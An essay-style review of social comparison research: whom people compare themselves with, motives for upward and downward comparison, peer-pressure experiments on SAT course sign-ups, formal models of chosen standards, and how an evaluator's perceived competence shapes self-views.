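Festinger may have been wrong to treat comparison with other people as a fallback for when objective information is missing. *Social Comparison Processes* cites work by Klein (1997) suggesting that relative standing usually influences people more than objective information does, unless that information is highly desirable. A student who knows she answered 85% of the questions correctly may still care more about whether her classmates did better.

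### Shared status and relevance

Robert Merton's condition was easier to meet than Festinger's. He proposed that people compare themselves with a group only if they perceive or imagine some similarity in status. He based this on the Army surveys, in which married soldiers could compare themselves with unmarried soldiers, who shared their Army service, or with married friends who were still civilians. According to Forsyth, the first comparison left them dissatisfied, and the second left them more so.

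One shared status is therefore enough to meet Merton's condition, but almost any two people share one. The clerk and the film star may both be 40-year-old women who grew up in the same town. The condition rules out very little unless we specify which statuses count.

In 1955 the sociologist Ralph Turner suggested that people compare themselves only with groups relevant to the aspect of themselves they are judging, and that a group whose standing is far too high or too low has no meaning for them. *Reference Groups* illustrates this with the Amba of east Africa, who worked for Europeans for much less than they charged employers from another tribe. They told the anthropologist Edward Winter that Europeans were on a much higher social plane, so comparisons were out of the question. Europeans were already so rich that more wealth would not change the Amba's standing relative to them. The employers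 from the other tribe were presumably close enough for their gains to matter.

The Amba knew that Europeans were richer, but they tolerated the gap because they did not see themselves as competing with Europeans. Runciman had suggested a different reason for tolerating inequality, which is that people don't realise how large it is. The Amba case is unusually good evidence because the explanation came from the Amba themselves, not from a researcher trying to account for their wages. Still, people can give a dignified reason for accepting a low wage when the real reason is that a powerful employer won't pay more.

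Turner's principle also conflicts with Marx's story of the hut and the palace. If a palace is too grand to be relevant, the man in the hut beside it should be as content as before. Hyman's interviews included some cases like Marx's, in which a contrast in status made people notice a group. A large difference in status can therefore either prompt a comparison or prevent one, and nobody has established how large it must be to prevent one. Without an independent measure of that threshold, a researcher could explain any missing comparison by calling the group irrelevant, which would make Turner's principle circular.

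### Similar in what?

In 1977, George Goethals and John Darley pointed out a gap in Festinger's hypothesis. People compare themselves with someone to find out that person's ability or opinion. If they choose someone because the person's ability is close to their own, they must already know what they are trying to find out.

Goethals and Darley's solution was that people compare themselves with others who are similar in "related attributes", meaning characteristics that should predict the result. Festinger had mentioned this possibility earlier. Suppose a woman of 50 runs ten kilometres in 55 minutes and wants to know whether that is good. She can look for women of about her age who train about as much as she does, and she can pick them before she knows their times.

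Comparisons with similar people are informative because they remove other explanations for the result. If an older runner who trains less often loses to a 20-year-old who trains every day, she can't tell whether she lacks talent, since age and training could account for the whole difference. Psychologists call this "discounting". If she beats the 20-year-old, she has more reason to think she is talented, because she won despite her disadvantages. This is called "augmentation". But she will usually lose such races, so she learns most reliably by comparing herself with runners who have the same advantages.

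People learn more about their opinions when others' agreement or disagreement is unexpected. A tenant who favours rent control learns little from another tenant who agrees with her, because both benefit from low rents. If a landlord agrees with her, self-interest is a much less likely explanation. She also has reason to reconsider if a tenant in the same position disagrees. Someone who wants to check an opinion may therefore do well to consult people unlike herself, which Festinger's hypothesis would not suggest.

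Schoolchildren also consult different people on different questions. *Social Comparison Processes* cites a study by Young and Ferguson (1979) of pupils in grades 5, 7, 9 and 12. In every grade, pupils turned to their parents to evaluate moral issues, but they typically looked to other young people on social ones, especially when they were older. A 17-year-old resembles her friends much more than her parents, but she may think her parents know more about right and wrong.

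A 1982 review by Ladd Wheeler and colleagues found extensive support for the related-attributes hypothesis, but later work qualified it. Kulik and Gump (1997) found that information about related attributes affected people only when they lacked information about relative performance. Joanne Wood's 1989 review found that people choose to compare themselves with others who share their characteristics even when those characteristics are irrelevant to what they are judging. For example, they compare themselves with people of their own sex on abilities unrelated to sex.

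Women earn less than men but don't necessarily consider it unfair. *Social Comparison Processes* attributes this to their comparing their pay with other women's rather than with that of men, even men in the same occupation. As a result, they think they are entitled to less. Under the related-attributes hypothesis, a female accountant should compare herself with accountants of equal experience, whatever their sex. If she considers only the women among them, and those women are all underpaid, her own salary will look normal.

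People's beliefs also affect which similarities they notice. In research on couples that VanYperen and Buunk reviewed in 1994, people with egalitarian views of sex roles tended to compare themselves with their partners, while those with traditional views used reference groups. A woman who thinks housework is women's work may ask whether she does more of it than her friends, while one who thinks it is everyone's work may compare herself with her husband. Researchers therefore can't judge similarity from two people's characteristics alone.

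### When a better-paid person is tolerable

Workers in Martin Patchen's study minded a pay gap less when age or education seemed to justify it, which helps explain why people don't always choose the most informative comparison. A 25-year-old machinist might earn less than two workmates, a 50-year-old man who has been there for decades and a man his own age with the same training. He can look up to the older man without feeling badly treated, and may even expect to earn as much one day. Comparing himself with the younger man would give him a much better idea of whether the company is paying him fairly, but would also be more likely to make him angry.

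Patchen's results, as *Reference Groups* interprets them, suggest that people who compare themselves with someone higher tend to pick someone whose other attributes justify the gap. When they choose someone with the same attributes, they are less likely to look upward. If so, a worker can compare himself with many people and still avoid the comparison that would reveal a problem. Whether he avoids it depends partly on what he wants from the comparison, such as hope or reassurance.

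People can explain away an outsider's success more easily than the success of someone in their own group. Major and colleagues found in 1993 that people who compared unfavourably with members of their own group reported lower self-esteem and more depressed feelings than those who compared unfavourably with outsiders.

### Who is in view

A person may never compare herself with someone ideal for the purpose because she doesn't know that person exists. Institutions determine much of what people know about each other. An army puts everyone's rank on their sleeve, and a firm with published pay grades tells its employees who is one step above them. *Reference Groups* suggests that such arrangements drew soldiers' attention to certain groups, which would explain why better-placed soldiers made comparisons that left them feeling deprived. Patchen found that informal social influences can do the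 same. A worker whose friends complain every lunchtime about electricians' pay will find it hard not to think about it too.

Everyday contact also matters. In 1950 Festinger, Schachter and Kurt Back published a study of Westgate and Westgate West, two housing developments that housed randomly assigned students and their families. Forsyth reports that residents became closest to the people they met most often because their homes or mailboxes were near each other. Their attitudes then followed these networks of friends, and each small group developed its own standards.

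The random placement makes this good evidence about contact. In most neighbourhoods, people live near others with similar incomes and tastes, so a researcher can't easily tell whether proximity or similarity brought them together. At Westgate, almost everyone was a student or a student's relative, and they hadn't chosen their neighbours. The evidence about people who disagreed with their group is weaker. They tended to be isolated or to misjudge what others thought, but holding an unpopular opinion can also isolate a person.

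Newcomers' attitudes can change quickly when they meet people with more experience. Forsyth describes Army recruits who said they were ready for battle, while few veterans showed any enthusiasm for it. When recruits joined established combat squads, they soon lost their eagerness. The veterans weren't especially similar to the recruits, but they were close by and had seen combat.

The sociologist David Gartrell argued in 1987 that researchers should study people's social networks to learn whether they seek out comparisons or passively accept the ones around them. The California salary website offers some evidence that they seek them out. Staff who could have looked up any state employee mostly looked up colleagues in their own department, though this may reflect whose names they knew.

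### The same student among different classmates

The people around someone can also see what she does. Bursztyn and Jensen tested the effect of this visibility in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?* (2015). They offered a free online course to prepare for the SAT, a college entrance exam, to 825 eleventh-grade students at four high schools in a poor part of Los Angeles.

The students filled in a form in class to say whether they wanted the course. About half, chosen at random, got a form promising to keep their decision private from everyone, *including* the other students in the room. The other forms differed only in saying "except" instead of "including", so those students expected their classmates to find out.

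Some of the classes were advanced "honours" classes. Many students took honours in some subjects but not others, so who they were sitting with depended on when the researchers happened to arrive.

| Students | Type of class | Signed up in private | Effect of a public decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Non-honours | 72% | 11 points lower |
| Everyone | Honours | 92% | 1 point higher (not significant) |
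| Taking one to three honours classes | Non-honours | 85% | 15 to 17 points lower |
| Taking one to three honours classes | Honours | 86% | 7 to 9 points higher |

Honours students may differ from other students in ambition, family background and much else, so the results for all students could have several explanations. The results for students who took both kinds of class are more convincing, because Bursztyn and Jensen compared students taking the same number of honours classes, who should have been alike whichever room they were in. When the decision was public, these students were over 20 percentage points more likely to sign up if they were sitting with their honours classmates.

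The drop in non-honours classes is better established than the rise in honours classes, which was only marginally significant. Bursztyn and Jensen reported effects of 25 points in each direction in an earlier working-paper version, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

When these students decided in private, the type of class made almost no difference. If sitting among honours students had led them to think of themselves as honours students and adopt that group's standards, their private decisions should have changed too. They seem instead to have kept their own view of the course and adjusted their public decisions to suit the people who would know about them. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in 1955, when they asked people to judge the length of lines while confederates gave obviously wrong answers. Forsyth notes that people went along with the errors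 less often when they answered anonymously from a booth.

Students who held back may also have misread their classmates, much as the first-years at Bennington overestimated how conservative theirs were. In the non-honours classes, 65% of those who took no honours subjects signed up when they could do so privately, so a student who refused the course to fit in was avoiding something that most of the class wanted.

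Wanting to be popular seems to have mattered. In non-honours classes, making the decision public reduced sign-ups by 20 percentage points among students who thought it important to be popular, and by a statistically insignificant 4 points among the rest. However, the difference between the two effects was not significant under the stricter statistical tests.

Bursztyn and Jensen found a similar reaction in computer-based remedial courses at over 100 schools. In September 2011 the software began displaying the names of the top three scorers in each class, in the school and among all users. Performance fell by 24% overall and by 40% among students who had been in the top quarter of their class, while the weakest students improved slightly. The best students reduced their effort on the first day, mostly by attempting fewer questions.

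The company had introduced the rankings to motivate students, but some apparently did not want their classmates to see them at the top. Because every school got the rankings at the same time, this is weaker evidence than the sign-up experiment. Some students may have relaxed after learning they were ahead, although they would have had little time to do so on the first day.

*Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen, 2018) describes a later experiment in which peer pressure reduced sign-ups for SAT preparation by almost the same amount in two settings, but for different reasons. In one, students wanted to hide that they were making an effort, and in the other they wanted to hide low ability. So knowing whose judgment someone worries about doesn't tell us what standard they think those people apply.

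AIBM, a research institute concerned with boys and men, reanalysed the Los Angeles data and argued that boys see academic effort as conflicting with a masculine identity. If so, other boys would be the audience that matters most to them. But Bursztyn and Jensen had reported only small differences between boys and girls, few of them statistically significant, so the case for a specifically male explanation is weak.

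### The previous guests in a hotel room

A situation might also influence people when no one is watching. In 2008 Noah Goldstein and colleagues reported experiments in which hotel guests found cards asking them to reuse their towels. A card saying that most guests who had stayed in the same room had reused theirs worked better than cards about the hotel's guests in general or about other groups.

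This is surprising, because sharing a room number with a stranger is a trivial similarity that has no bearing on whether someone should reuse a towel. The previous guests would also never find out. If the result is reliable, people sometimes follow a group simply because it shares their immediate surroundings. But some later replications found a weaker effect or none at all, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result. The older evidence from Westgate is a better reason to think that nearby people have more influence, although neighbours there, unlike the hotel guests, talked to each other.

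### Whom people say they compare their incomes with

Surveys can show which comparisons people commonly make outside experiments. Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik (2010) used a European survey that asked people whose income they were most likely to compare with their own. The most common answer was colleagues. In rural China, John Knight and colleagues (2009) found that most people compared themselves only with others in their own village.

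The similarity and visibility conditions would both predict these two answers, so the answers can't show which condition matters more. Colleagues have similar jobs and sit near each other, and villagers have similar farms and can see each other's houses. To separate the two conditions, a survey would need to include respondents such as live-in servants, who know a lot about people unlike themselves, or the only doctor on an island, who has hardly any contact with similar people.

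Social media let people compare themselves with similar people they have never met. A doctor can now see the holidays and kitchens of hundreds of other doctors she doesn't know. People mostly post the better parts of their lives, so what she sees is not typical. Studies have linked frequent comparison with better-off users to lower well-being, but unhappy people may also be more inclined to make such comparisons.

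Surveys of this kind miss some comparisons. A person who chooses "colleagues" from a list may compare herself with them every day and hardly care, yet be upset for a week after visiting a rich cousin, whom she may be too embarrassed to mention. She may also compare her income mainly with what she earned five years ago, which a question about other people won't reveal. People don't always know who has influenced them, as Sherif found when most of his participants denied that the group had affected their guesses about the light.

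Experiments such as Hyman's don't rely on people's own accounts, but the researcher chooses the comparison. Records of what people choose to look up, such as visits to a salary website, avoid both problems. But they leave out the comparisons people make without searching, such as noticing a neighbour's new car.

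## How self-improvement and self-protection shape the choice of comparison

A person who knows many people similar enough to compare herself with may still prefer some comparisons to others. Suppose a 17-year-old violinist is deciding whether to apply to a conservatory. She could compare herself with the best player in her youth orchestra, the worst, or someone about as good as she is. Her choice may depend on what she wants from the comparison.

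Festinger's theory predicts that a player who wants an accurate idea of her chances will compare herself with someone close to her own level. If she wants to play better, she has reason to make an upward comparison, with a better player whose technique she can study. After a bad lesson she may only want comfort, which a downward comparison, with a worse player, should provide. Psychologists call these motives self-evaluation, self-improvement and self-enhancement, which here means feeling better about oneself rather than becoming more skilled.

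The direction of a comparison doesn't reveal the motive, though. The violinist may listen to the best player because she hopes to be reassured that she is nearly as good. She may also listen to a worse player to learn which mistakes to avoid.

### Do people under threat look down?

In 1981 Thomas Wills argued that people whose self-esteem or well-being is under threat tend to compare themselves with someone worse off, because this makes them feel better. Some earlier experiments supported him. In one, published by Hakmiller in 1966, participants learned that they had scored high on hostility towards their parents and could then see one other person's score. Those who had heard that such hostility was a serious flaw tended to pick someone who was probably even more hostile. *Pushing, Coasting, Disengaging* (Diel, 2021) cites a 1985 study in which students who had done badly in an exam avoided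 comparing themselves with more successful students and preferred comparisons with less successful ones.

A much larger body of evidence points the other way. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) combined the results of more than 60 years of research. In a typical study of choice, people take a test, learn how they did and pick whose result they want to see. When people were not under threat and had to choose between someone better and someone worse, they strongly preferred someone better. The meta-analysis found no sign that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had produced this preference. It also found no evidence that people under threat mostly choose someone worse.

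So threatened people don't generally compare themselves with people who are worse off. *Social comparison threat and coping* describes the research as suggesting that threat strengthens the preference for comparing oneself with people who are better off. That would also count against a weaker version of Wills's claim, that threatened people compare themselves with the worse off somewhat more often than other people do.

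The preference for upward comparison became less clear when participants could also choose someone at their own level, so part of it may come from having to choose between better and worse. People also ask to see scores to get information, and they can learn what is possible from the top score. Someone who wants comfort may not look for a score at all.

In the 1980s Joanne Wood, Shelley Taylor and Rosemary Lichtman interviewed women with breast cancer and found that they mostly compared themselves with patients who were worse off. Taylor and Marci Lobel later suggested that people under threat judge their own condition against people doing worse, but want information from and contact with people doing better. A patient may tell herself she is lucky compared with a woman whose cancer has spread, and still want to meet long-term survivors. This distinction would explain why the interviews fit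 Wills's theory better than the experiments do. However, interviews with patients alone can't show how often the same women would have compared themselves with people worse off if they had been well.

Morality may be an exception to people's preference for comparing themselves with those who do better. Diel reports that people avoid comparing themselves with more moral people, and argues that they do so because being a good person is so central to their identity. People can apparently take comfort in being more honest than a notorious fraudster, even though an ambitious athlete learns nothing from being faster than someone who never exercises. One study found that meat-eaters judged vegetarians more harshly when the vegetarians gave moral reasons for not eating meat.

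### What seeing a better performer does

Seeing a better performer usually lowers people's opinion of themselves. Psychologists call this contrast, because the self-rating moves away from the other person. In assimilation it moves towards the other person, as when the violinist hears a brilliant friend play and concludes that she must be talented too. Gerber and colleagues found that contrast was by far the most common response. In experiments that varied how participants stood relative to someone else, estimated effects ranged from −0.65 to −0.75 on ratings of ability and from −0.65 to −0.83 on mood, with negative numbers indicating contrast. Even when experimenters first prompted participants to think about similarities, assimilation was very weak.

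In studies with a control group that made no comparison, seeing someone better lowered self-evaluations about as much as seeing someone worse raised them. This conflicts with the California pay experiment, in which low earners became less satisfied but high earners did not become more satisfied. The laboratory results are not a strong reason to doubt the finding about pay, because few of the laboratory studies had such a control group and most people care more about their salary than about their score on an unfamiliar test.

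Contrast also occurs on social media. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* combined experiments from 48 articles with 7,679 participants. Seeing people who seemed better off lowered self-evaluations and mood by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with seeing worse-off people or neutral material. The effect was largest for body image. Most of the experiments concerned appearance, so they are weaker evidence of how people react to someone else's career or exam results.

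In the same analysis, Gerber and colleagues speculated that people compare themselves with those who are doing better, even though it usually makes them feel worse, because they don't expect it to. In their account, most people think they are better than average, so they compare upward to confirm that they are close to the best and are then disappointed. If so, many upward comparisons are failed attempts at self-enhancement and have little to do with self-improvement.

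Another possibility is that people accept feeling worse because it makes them work harder. Diel and colleagues asked 454 people in Germany to report their everyday comparisons for five days. Comparisons with someone better were associated with more effort, unless the gap was so large that people gave up. Comparisons with someone worse were associated with less effort, which the researchers called "coasting". Studying everyday comparisons is an advantage over a laboratory test, but people who are already keen to improve may be more likely to notice better performers.

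Whether a better performer discourages people seems to depend partly on whether they think they could do as well. In 1997 Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about an outstanding final-year student. First-year students who read the article rated themselves more highly than first-years who had not, but there was no such difference among fourth-year students. The first-years still had time to achieve something similar, so they may have felt the kind of hope Hirschman called the tunnel effect.

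### Falk and Knell's model

If a high standard makes people work harder but feel worse, they have to decide how high to aim. *Choosing the Joneses* (Falk and Knell, 2004) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, people choose part of the standard they compare themselves with, which economists had usually treated as fixed.

In a slightly simplified notation, each person maximises:

satisfaction = ln(c − θr) + b ln(1 − e) + θqm ln(g)

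The symbols mean the following:

- *e* is effort, from 0 to 1, and *a* is ability. The outcome *c* equals *a* × *e*.
- *g* is the standard the person chooses, and *x* is the standard that other people or circumstances force on her.
- *r* is the overall standard, (1 − q)x + qg, where *q* is the share of it that she controls.
- *θ* is how much comparison matters to her, *b* is how much she values leisure, and *m* is how strongly a high goal motivates her.

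Because of the logarithm, ln, each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. The first term falls when the standard rises, because the same outcome then looks less impressive. The last term rises with the chosen standard, because people find hard work less unpleasant when they have a high goal.

To find the best standard, suppose she raises *g* slightly. The first term falls at the rate θq ÷ (c − θr), and the last term rises at the rate θqm ÷ g. At the best choice these rates are equal, so g = m(c − θr). The same reasoning about effort gives a − c = b(c − θr). Solving the two equations together gives:

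g = m[a − θ(1 − q)x] ÷ (1 + b + θqm)

People with more ability choose higher standards. A talented violinist can measure herself against excellent players because she will come fairly close to them. A weak player who did the same would also be motivated, but would fall so far short that the comparison wouldn't be worth making.

The table gives some invented examples, with *b* = 1 and *θ* = ½, for people who choose their standard freely (*q* = 1).

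| Ability (*a*) | Motivating effect (*m*) | Chosen standard (*g*) | Outcome (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 60 | 45 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 1 | 40 | 60 |

People choose a standard above what they achieve when high goals are very motivating, and below it when high goals motivate them less, as in the last row. The model therefore predicts that more able people have higher standards, but not that people generally compare themselves with those who do better. Falk and Knell also think the model explains why people compare themselves with similar others, but this is true only loosely, since the person in the last row chose a standard a third lower than her own outcome.

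Falk and Knell tested the prediction about ability on 255 students at two universities in Zurich. They measured each student's chosen standard by the grade the student aspired to in the final university exam, and ability by the student's high-school grade. Students with better school grades aimed higher, even after controlling for sex, age, subject and several other factors. Women aimed lower than men despite slightly better school grades. Falk and Knell suggest that women may care more about comparison, because in their model people who care more about it work harder but lower their standard to protect themselves.

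But an aspired grade is a goal and not necessarily a comparison with anyone. A student who usually gets a 5 may aim for a 5 without thinking about other students, so any theory in which people base their goals on their past results would make the same prediction. About 80% of the students agreed that high goals make them try harder, which supports one side of the trade-off. Nobody measured the other side, whether students with higher goals felt worse about their grades.

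The model also doesn't account for people giving up, which Diel describes. In the formula, a higher goal always makes work feel easier, so people avoid very high standards only because they dislike falling short of them. If people also give up when a standard is out of reach, the weak violinist would get neither comfort nor motivation from comparing herself with a famous soloist.

### When the better performer is a friend

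In the 1980s the psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed the self-evaluation maintenance model to explain how people react when someone close to them does better. Suppose the violinist's best friend gets into the conservatory and she does not. The violin is central to how she sees herself, so her friend's success makes her feel like a failure, and it hurts more because they are close. If the friend had won a swimming race instead, the violinist could have enjoyed the success and boasted about it.

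According to Tesser, a musician whose friend plays better than she does can protect herself by changing any of the things that make the comparison painful. She can see less of her friend. She can decide that music matters less to her than she thought, and perhaps take up medicine. Or she can reduce the gap in performance, either by practising more or by not telling her friend about the next competition.

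Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested the last possibility in 1980 with a word game in which men gave clues to a friend and to strangers. The men tended to give their friends easier clues when the experimenters presented it as just a game, but tended to give the strangers easier clues when they presented it as a test of important abilities. This is good evidence for the model because the experimenters changed how much the game mattered and saw the favouritism reverse. In a later study of schoolchildren, Tesser and his colleagues found that children tended to be better than their close friends at activities the children cared about, and worse at activities they didn't. That result is harder to interpret, since a child who is the best in her circle at maths may come to care about maths for ordinary reasons, such as praise from teachers.

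The 2018 meta-analysis by Gerber and colleagues gives some support to the claim about closeness. According to the social media analysis, it found stronger effects on people's ratings of their own ability when the better performer was someone close to them. More recently, *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness* describes two experiments in which students who compared themselves with people who did better academically made less considerate choices towards strangers. In the second, they also felt more threatened, as Tesser's model predicts. But some of the differences were not significant on an adjusted measure, and a study of behaviour towards strangers can't show whether people distance themselves from a successful friend.

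Friends don't always react this way. In 2002 Wendi Gardner and her colleagues found that a friend's success was less threatening when people thought of themselves as part of a relationship. A violinist who thinks of herself and her friend as a duo may be proud of the friend's place at the conservatory.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness. Whether the violinist avoids her friend, loses interest in music or practises harder, a researcher can say afterwards that she was protecting her self-esteem. The word game results are more convincing than such explanations because the model predicted in advance when friends would get less help.

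### How stigmatised groups protect their self-esteem

In 1989 Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major tried to explain why people in stigmatised groups often have fairly high self-esteem even though others look down on them. They suggested that belonging to a stigmatised group gives people ways to protect their self-esteem. A woman at an engineering firm, for example, might compare her pay only with that of other women, decide that promotion isn't very important, or blame a bad review on her manager's prejudice.

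Plenty of evidence, including that on women's pay, shows that people compare themselves within their own group, but it doesn't show that they do it to protect themselves. A woman who works mainly with other women may know only what they earn, and may think they are the people most like her. Comparing within the group can also backfire, because doing worse than one of its members tends to hurt more than doing worse than an outsider.

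The evidence on devaluing is mixed. Jason Osborne found in American school data that the link between grades and self-esteem weakened as Black students got older, especially among boys. They may have stopped caring about school, as Crocker and Major would predict, or they may have still cared but stopped trusting grades as a fair measure of ability. In 2001 Toni Schmader and her colleagues found that people tend to value whatever higher-status groups are good at, unless they think the difference in status is illegitimate. The engineer can't easily decide that promotion doesn't matter when her salary and everyone's respect depend on it.

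In 1991, Crocker, Major and their colleagues tested how people discount feedback. Black students received an evaluation from a white student. Some believed the evaluator could see them, and others believed the evaluator could not. A bad evaluation hurt their self-esteem less when they thought they could be seen, presumably because they could blame prejudice. Praise also did them less good in that case, perhaps because they suspected the evaluator was trying not to seem prejudiced.

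Discounting works only if people think the prejudice is unfair. In a 1993 study, Crocker and her colleagues had a man reject women as potential dates. Overweight women blamed their weight for the rejection, not the man, and felt worse than the other rejected women. A large 2014 meta-analysis by Michael Schmitt and colleagues found that people who perceive more discrimination against themselves generally have lower well-being. Believing that prejudice is everywhere is probably bad for people, even if blaming it may make a single bad evaluation hurt less.

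Differences in self-esteem between groups are also hard to explain by stigma alone. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Jean Twenge and Crocker found that Black Americans had higher average self-esteem than white Americans, while Hispanic, Asian and Native Americans had lower. All four minority groups face prejudice, so something else, such as culture, must explain why they differ.

### How free is the choice?

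People can't choose whose results they notice, even though they can choose whose to look up. Diel distinguishes comparisons that people seek from those they encounter, and points out that people compare themselves even with celebrities in magazines, whom they would never choose as a standard. A person can remind herself that such a comparison was unfair only after she has made it.

In Falk and Knell's model, a person might partly offset a standard that she can't avoid. Suppose she controls half of her overall standard (*q* = ½), has an ability of 100 and finds high goals very motivating (*m* = 4), with the other values as before. If the standard forced on her is 40, she chooses a standard of 120, which makes the overall standard 80. If the forced standard rises to 100, say because she has moved to a better orchestra, she lowers her own to 100. The overall standard still rises to 100, but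 it would have risen to 110 if she had not changed her own, so she has avoided only a third of the increase. She also works harder, which raises her outcome from 70 to 75, but she is less satisfied.

At the other extreme, when people fully control their standard, the forced standard has no effect on them. Falk and Knell point out that migrants would then move wherever wages were higher, even if they ended up near the bottom of their new society, because they could compare themselves with other people. Falk and Knell suggest that unrest would be unlikely even in a very unequal society for the same reason. The California pay experiment is evidence against complete control, since the lower-paid staff could have protected themselves by thinking about people who earned even less.

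Schools provide similar evidence. Herbert Marsh and his colleagues have repeatedly found that students with higher-achieving classmates think less of their own academic ability than equally able students in ordinary schools. This suggests that students can't choose their standards freely, since those in selective schools could otherwise compare themselves with teenagers in general and feel clever. Teachers in selective schools may also give lower marks for the same work, which may account for part of the effect, but students can't choose how they are graded either.

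Social media users have some choice over their comparisons, because they decide which accounts to follow and when to stop scrolling. But the social media analysis cites research in which Facebook users made about three comparisons in 20 minutes, while an older study of everyday life found about one a day. People mostly post their successes, so users also have few chances to compare themselves with someone worse off.

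The other forms of protection take longer. The violinist can stop going to her friend's concerts this week, but she can't stop caring about the violin just by deciding to. She has practised for ten years, her parents and teachers think of her as a musician, and she would have to find something else she believed was worth doing. Until then, if she stays in the youth orchestra, the conductor will keep seating the players by ability.

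## Whose evaluation people take seriously

The violinist in the youth orchestra compares her playing with that of the other violinists, but she may care much more about what her teacher thinks of it, even though the teacher plays far too well to be a useful comparison. Sociologists would call the teacher a significant other, meaning someone whose evaluation affects how a person evaluates herself. This sense of the term goes back to the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, and it can also cover a parent, an editor or a rival.

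People often have different judges for different parts of their lives. In an exploratory study of college students, Denzin (1966) distinguished role-specific significant others, who matter to someone in a particular role, from the orientational others that Kuhn wanted researchers to study. A violinist may listen to her teacher about her bowing and to her grandmother about whether she is selfish. Researchers who asked her only whose opinion matters to her would mix up the two kinds of judge.

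### Caring about an opinion and believing it

In his 1973 article "Which Significant Others?", the sociologist Morris Rosenberg distinguished valuing someone's opinion from believing it. A boy may long for his father's approval and still think his father knows nothing about drawing. If his father praises a sketch, he will be pleased, but he won't think any better of the sketch. The same boy may accept an examiner's verdict on his French without caring whether she likes him.

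Rosenberg used interviews with almost 2,000 schoolchildren in Baltimore. The children cared most about their mother's opinion of them, and their families generally mattered more to them than their classmates did. The interviewers also asked who would be right if a child and his mother disagreed about how smart he was. Younger children tended to trust their mother's judgment, while older ones more often trusted their own. A teenager can therefore still care what his mother thinks of him after he stops treating her as the authority on what he is like.

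Children were also more likely to care about someone's opinion if they believed that person thought well of them. Rosenberg suggested that people protect their self-esteem by being selective about whose opinions they value. But a mother who thinks highly of her son probably also spends time with him and looks after him, which would give him reason to care about her opinion even if he weren't trying to protect his self-esteem.

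Another weakness of these interviews is that they record what children *believe* others think. Psychologists call the influence of such beliefs on people's self-views "reflected appraisal", and *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st Century Looking Glass* notes that self-views also influence the beliefs. A girl who thinks she is clever may assume that her teachers think so too. McNulty and Swann, who studied college roommates, review evidence that people's beliefs about how others see them match their own self-views better than what those others actually think. A correlation between a child's self-esteem and what he believes his mother thinks of him may therefore be poor evidence of what she actually thinks or how much it affects him.

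The influence does seem to depend on who the judge is. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning describes research on members of another ethnic group whose self-esteem was only weakly related to how they thought European Americans saw them. They may not have valued those opinions, or they may have discounted them as prejudiced. This evidence is correlational, so the chapter also cites stronger evidence from experiments by Mark Baldwin and John Holmes. In one of them, 40 women pictured the faces of either two campus acquaintances or two older family members. Those who had pictured acquaintances later rated a sexually permissive piece of writing more highly. Baldwin and Holmes decided at random whom each woman pictured, so the imagined audience must have caused the difference. However, the women were rating a text rather than themselves.

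William Swann's other research suggests a limit to Rosenberg's argument about favourable judges. People with a low opinion of themselves, unlike those who think well of themselves, have to choose between a judge who favours them and one who agrees with them. In 1992 Swann and his colleagues let participants choose which of two evaluators to meet, and those with negative self-views tended to choose the one who had judged them unfavourably. They may have thought that this evaluator was more perceptive, or that meeting someone with a high opinion of them would end in disappointment.

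### An evaluator who seems able

The sociologist Murray Webster published a theory in 1969 that tried to isolate the role of a judge's competence. In the theory, a person accepts an evaluator as a "source" if she believes the evaluator is better able to judge performances than she is. She then agrees with the evaluator's verdicts and, after several, forms a matching view of her own ability. If she thinks she is good at the task, she is less willing to yield when a partner disagrees with her.

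Savage and Webster describe the experiment in *Source of Evaluations Reformulated and Analyzed*. Participants saw pairs of patterns that looked like very complex checkerboards and had to say which contained more white. Every pattern was exactly half white, and earlier testing had shown that people chose either one about equally often. A participant could therefore tell how well she was doing only from the evaluator, a voice on a tape.

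In the first phase, an evaluator judged the answers of two participants and favoured one over the other. The evaluator was supposedly good at the task for some pairs and bad at it for others. In the second phase, the two participants were told to reach joint decisions on new patterns. The experimenters made it appear that the participants disagreed, let them look again, and recorded how often each privately changed her answer.

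| Evaluator | Changed after favourable verdicts | Changed after unfavourable verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 20% | 52% | 32 points |
| Less able | 35% | 42% | 7 points |

The able evaluator's verdicts had a large effect on how much people trusted their own perception, while the less able evaluator's had a small one. This is unusually clean evidence that an evaluator's competence matters, because the participants had no reason to love, admire or fear a recorded voice.

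Savage and Webster found that the original theory didn't imply these results, because it left out how people behave if they ignore the evaluator. If such people never changed their answers, anyone who changed an answer after favourable verdicts must have accepted the evaluator. Since more people accept an able evaluator, favourable verdicts from the more able evaluator should have led to more changes than those from the less able one, but in the experiment they led to fewer.

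Their repair was to assume that people who ignore the evaluator change their answers at some intermediate rate. In simplified notation:

share of answers changed = A × C + (1 − A) × N

Here *A* is the probability that a participant accepts the evaluator, *C* is the probability that she changes an answer if she has accepted the verdict, and *N* is the probability that she changes it if she has ignored the verdict. *C* is low after favourable verdicts and high after unfavourable ones, but it doesn't depend on which evaluator gave them. The difference in how often participants changed their answers after the two kinds of verdict is therefore *A* multiplied by a fixed amount. That difference was 32 points for the able evaluator and 7 for the less able one, so participants must have been about 4.6 times as likely to accept the able one.

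The four percentages also fix *N* at about 39%, but they can't determine all five of the model's unknowns. The chance of accepting the less able evaluator's verdict could be anywhere from 11% to 22%, and the chance of accepting the able one's from 49% to 100%. If the first is 15%, the second is 69%, and people who accept a verdict change 11% of their answers after a good one and 58% after a bad one.

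These figures are imprecise because each percentage comes from only 18 to 20 people. Savage and Webster treated the percentages as if they had no sampling error, but the ratio would be nearly 11 if the true difference for the less able evaluator were 3 points, and about 3 if it were 11 points.

The model also assumes that people accept good and bad verdicts equally readily, which Rosenberg's argument gives some reason to doubt. The experiment can't test this assumption, because separate acceptance rates for praise and criticism would give the model even more unknowns with the same four numbers. Savage and Webster mention two other possibilities. A participant might think the evaluator is able but dishonest, in which case praise could lower her confidence. Or she might change her answers to keep her self-esteem or other people's approval, without changing her mind about her ability.

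### Status, and evaluators who disagree

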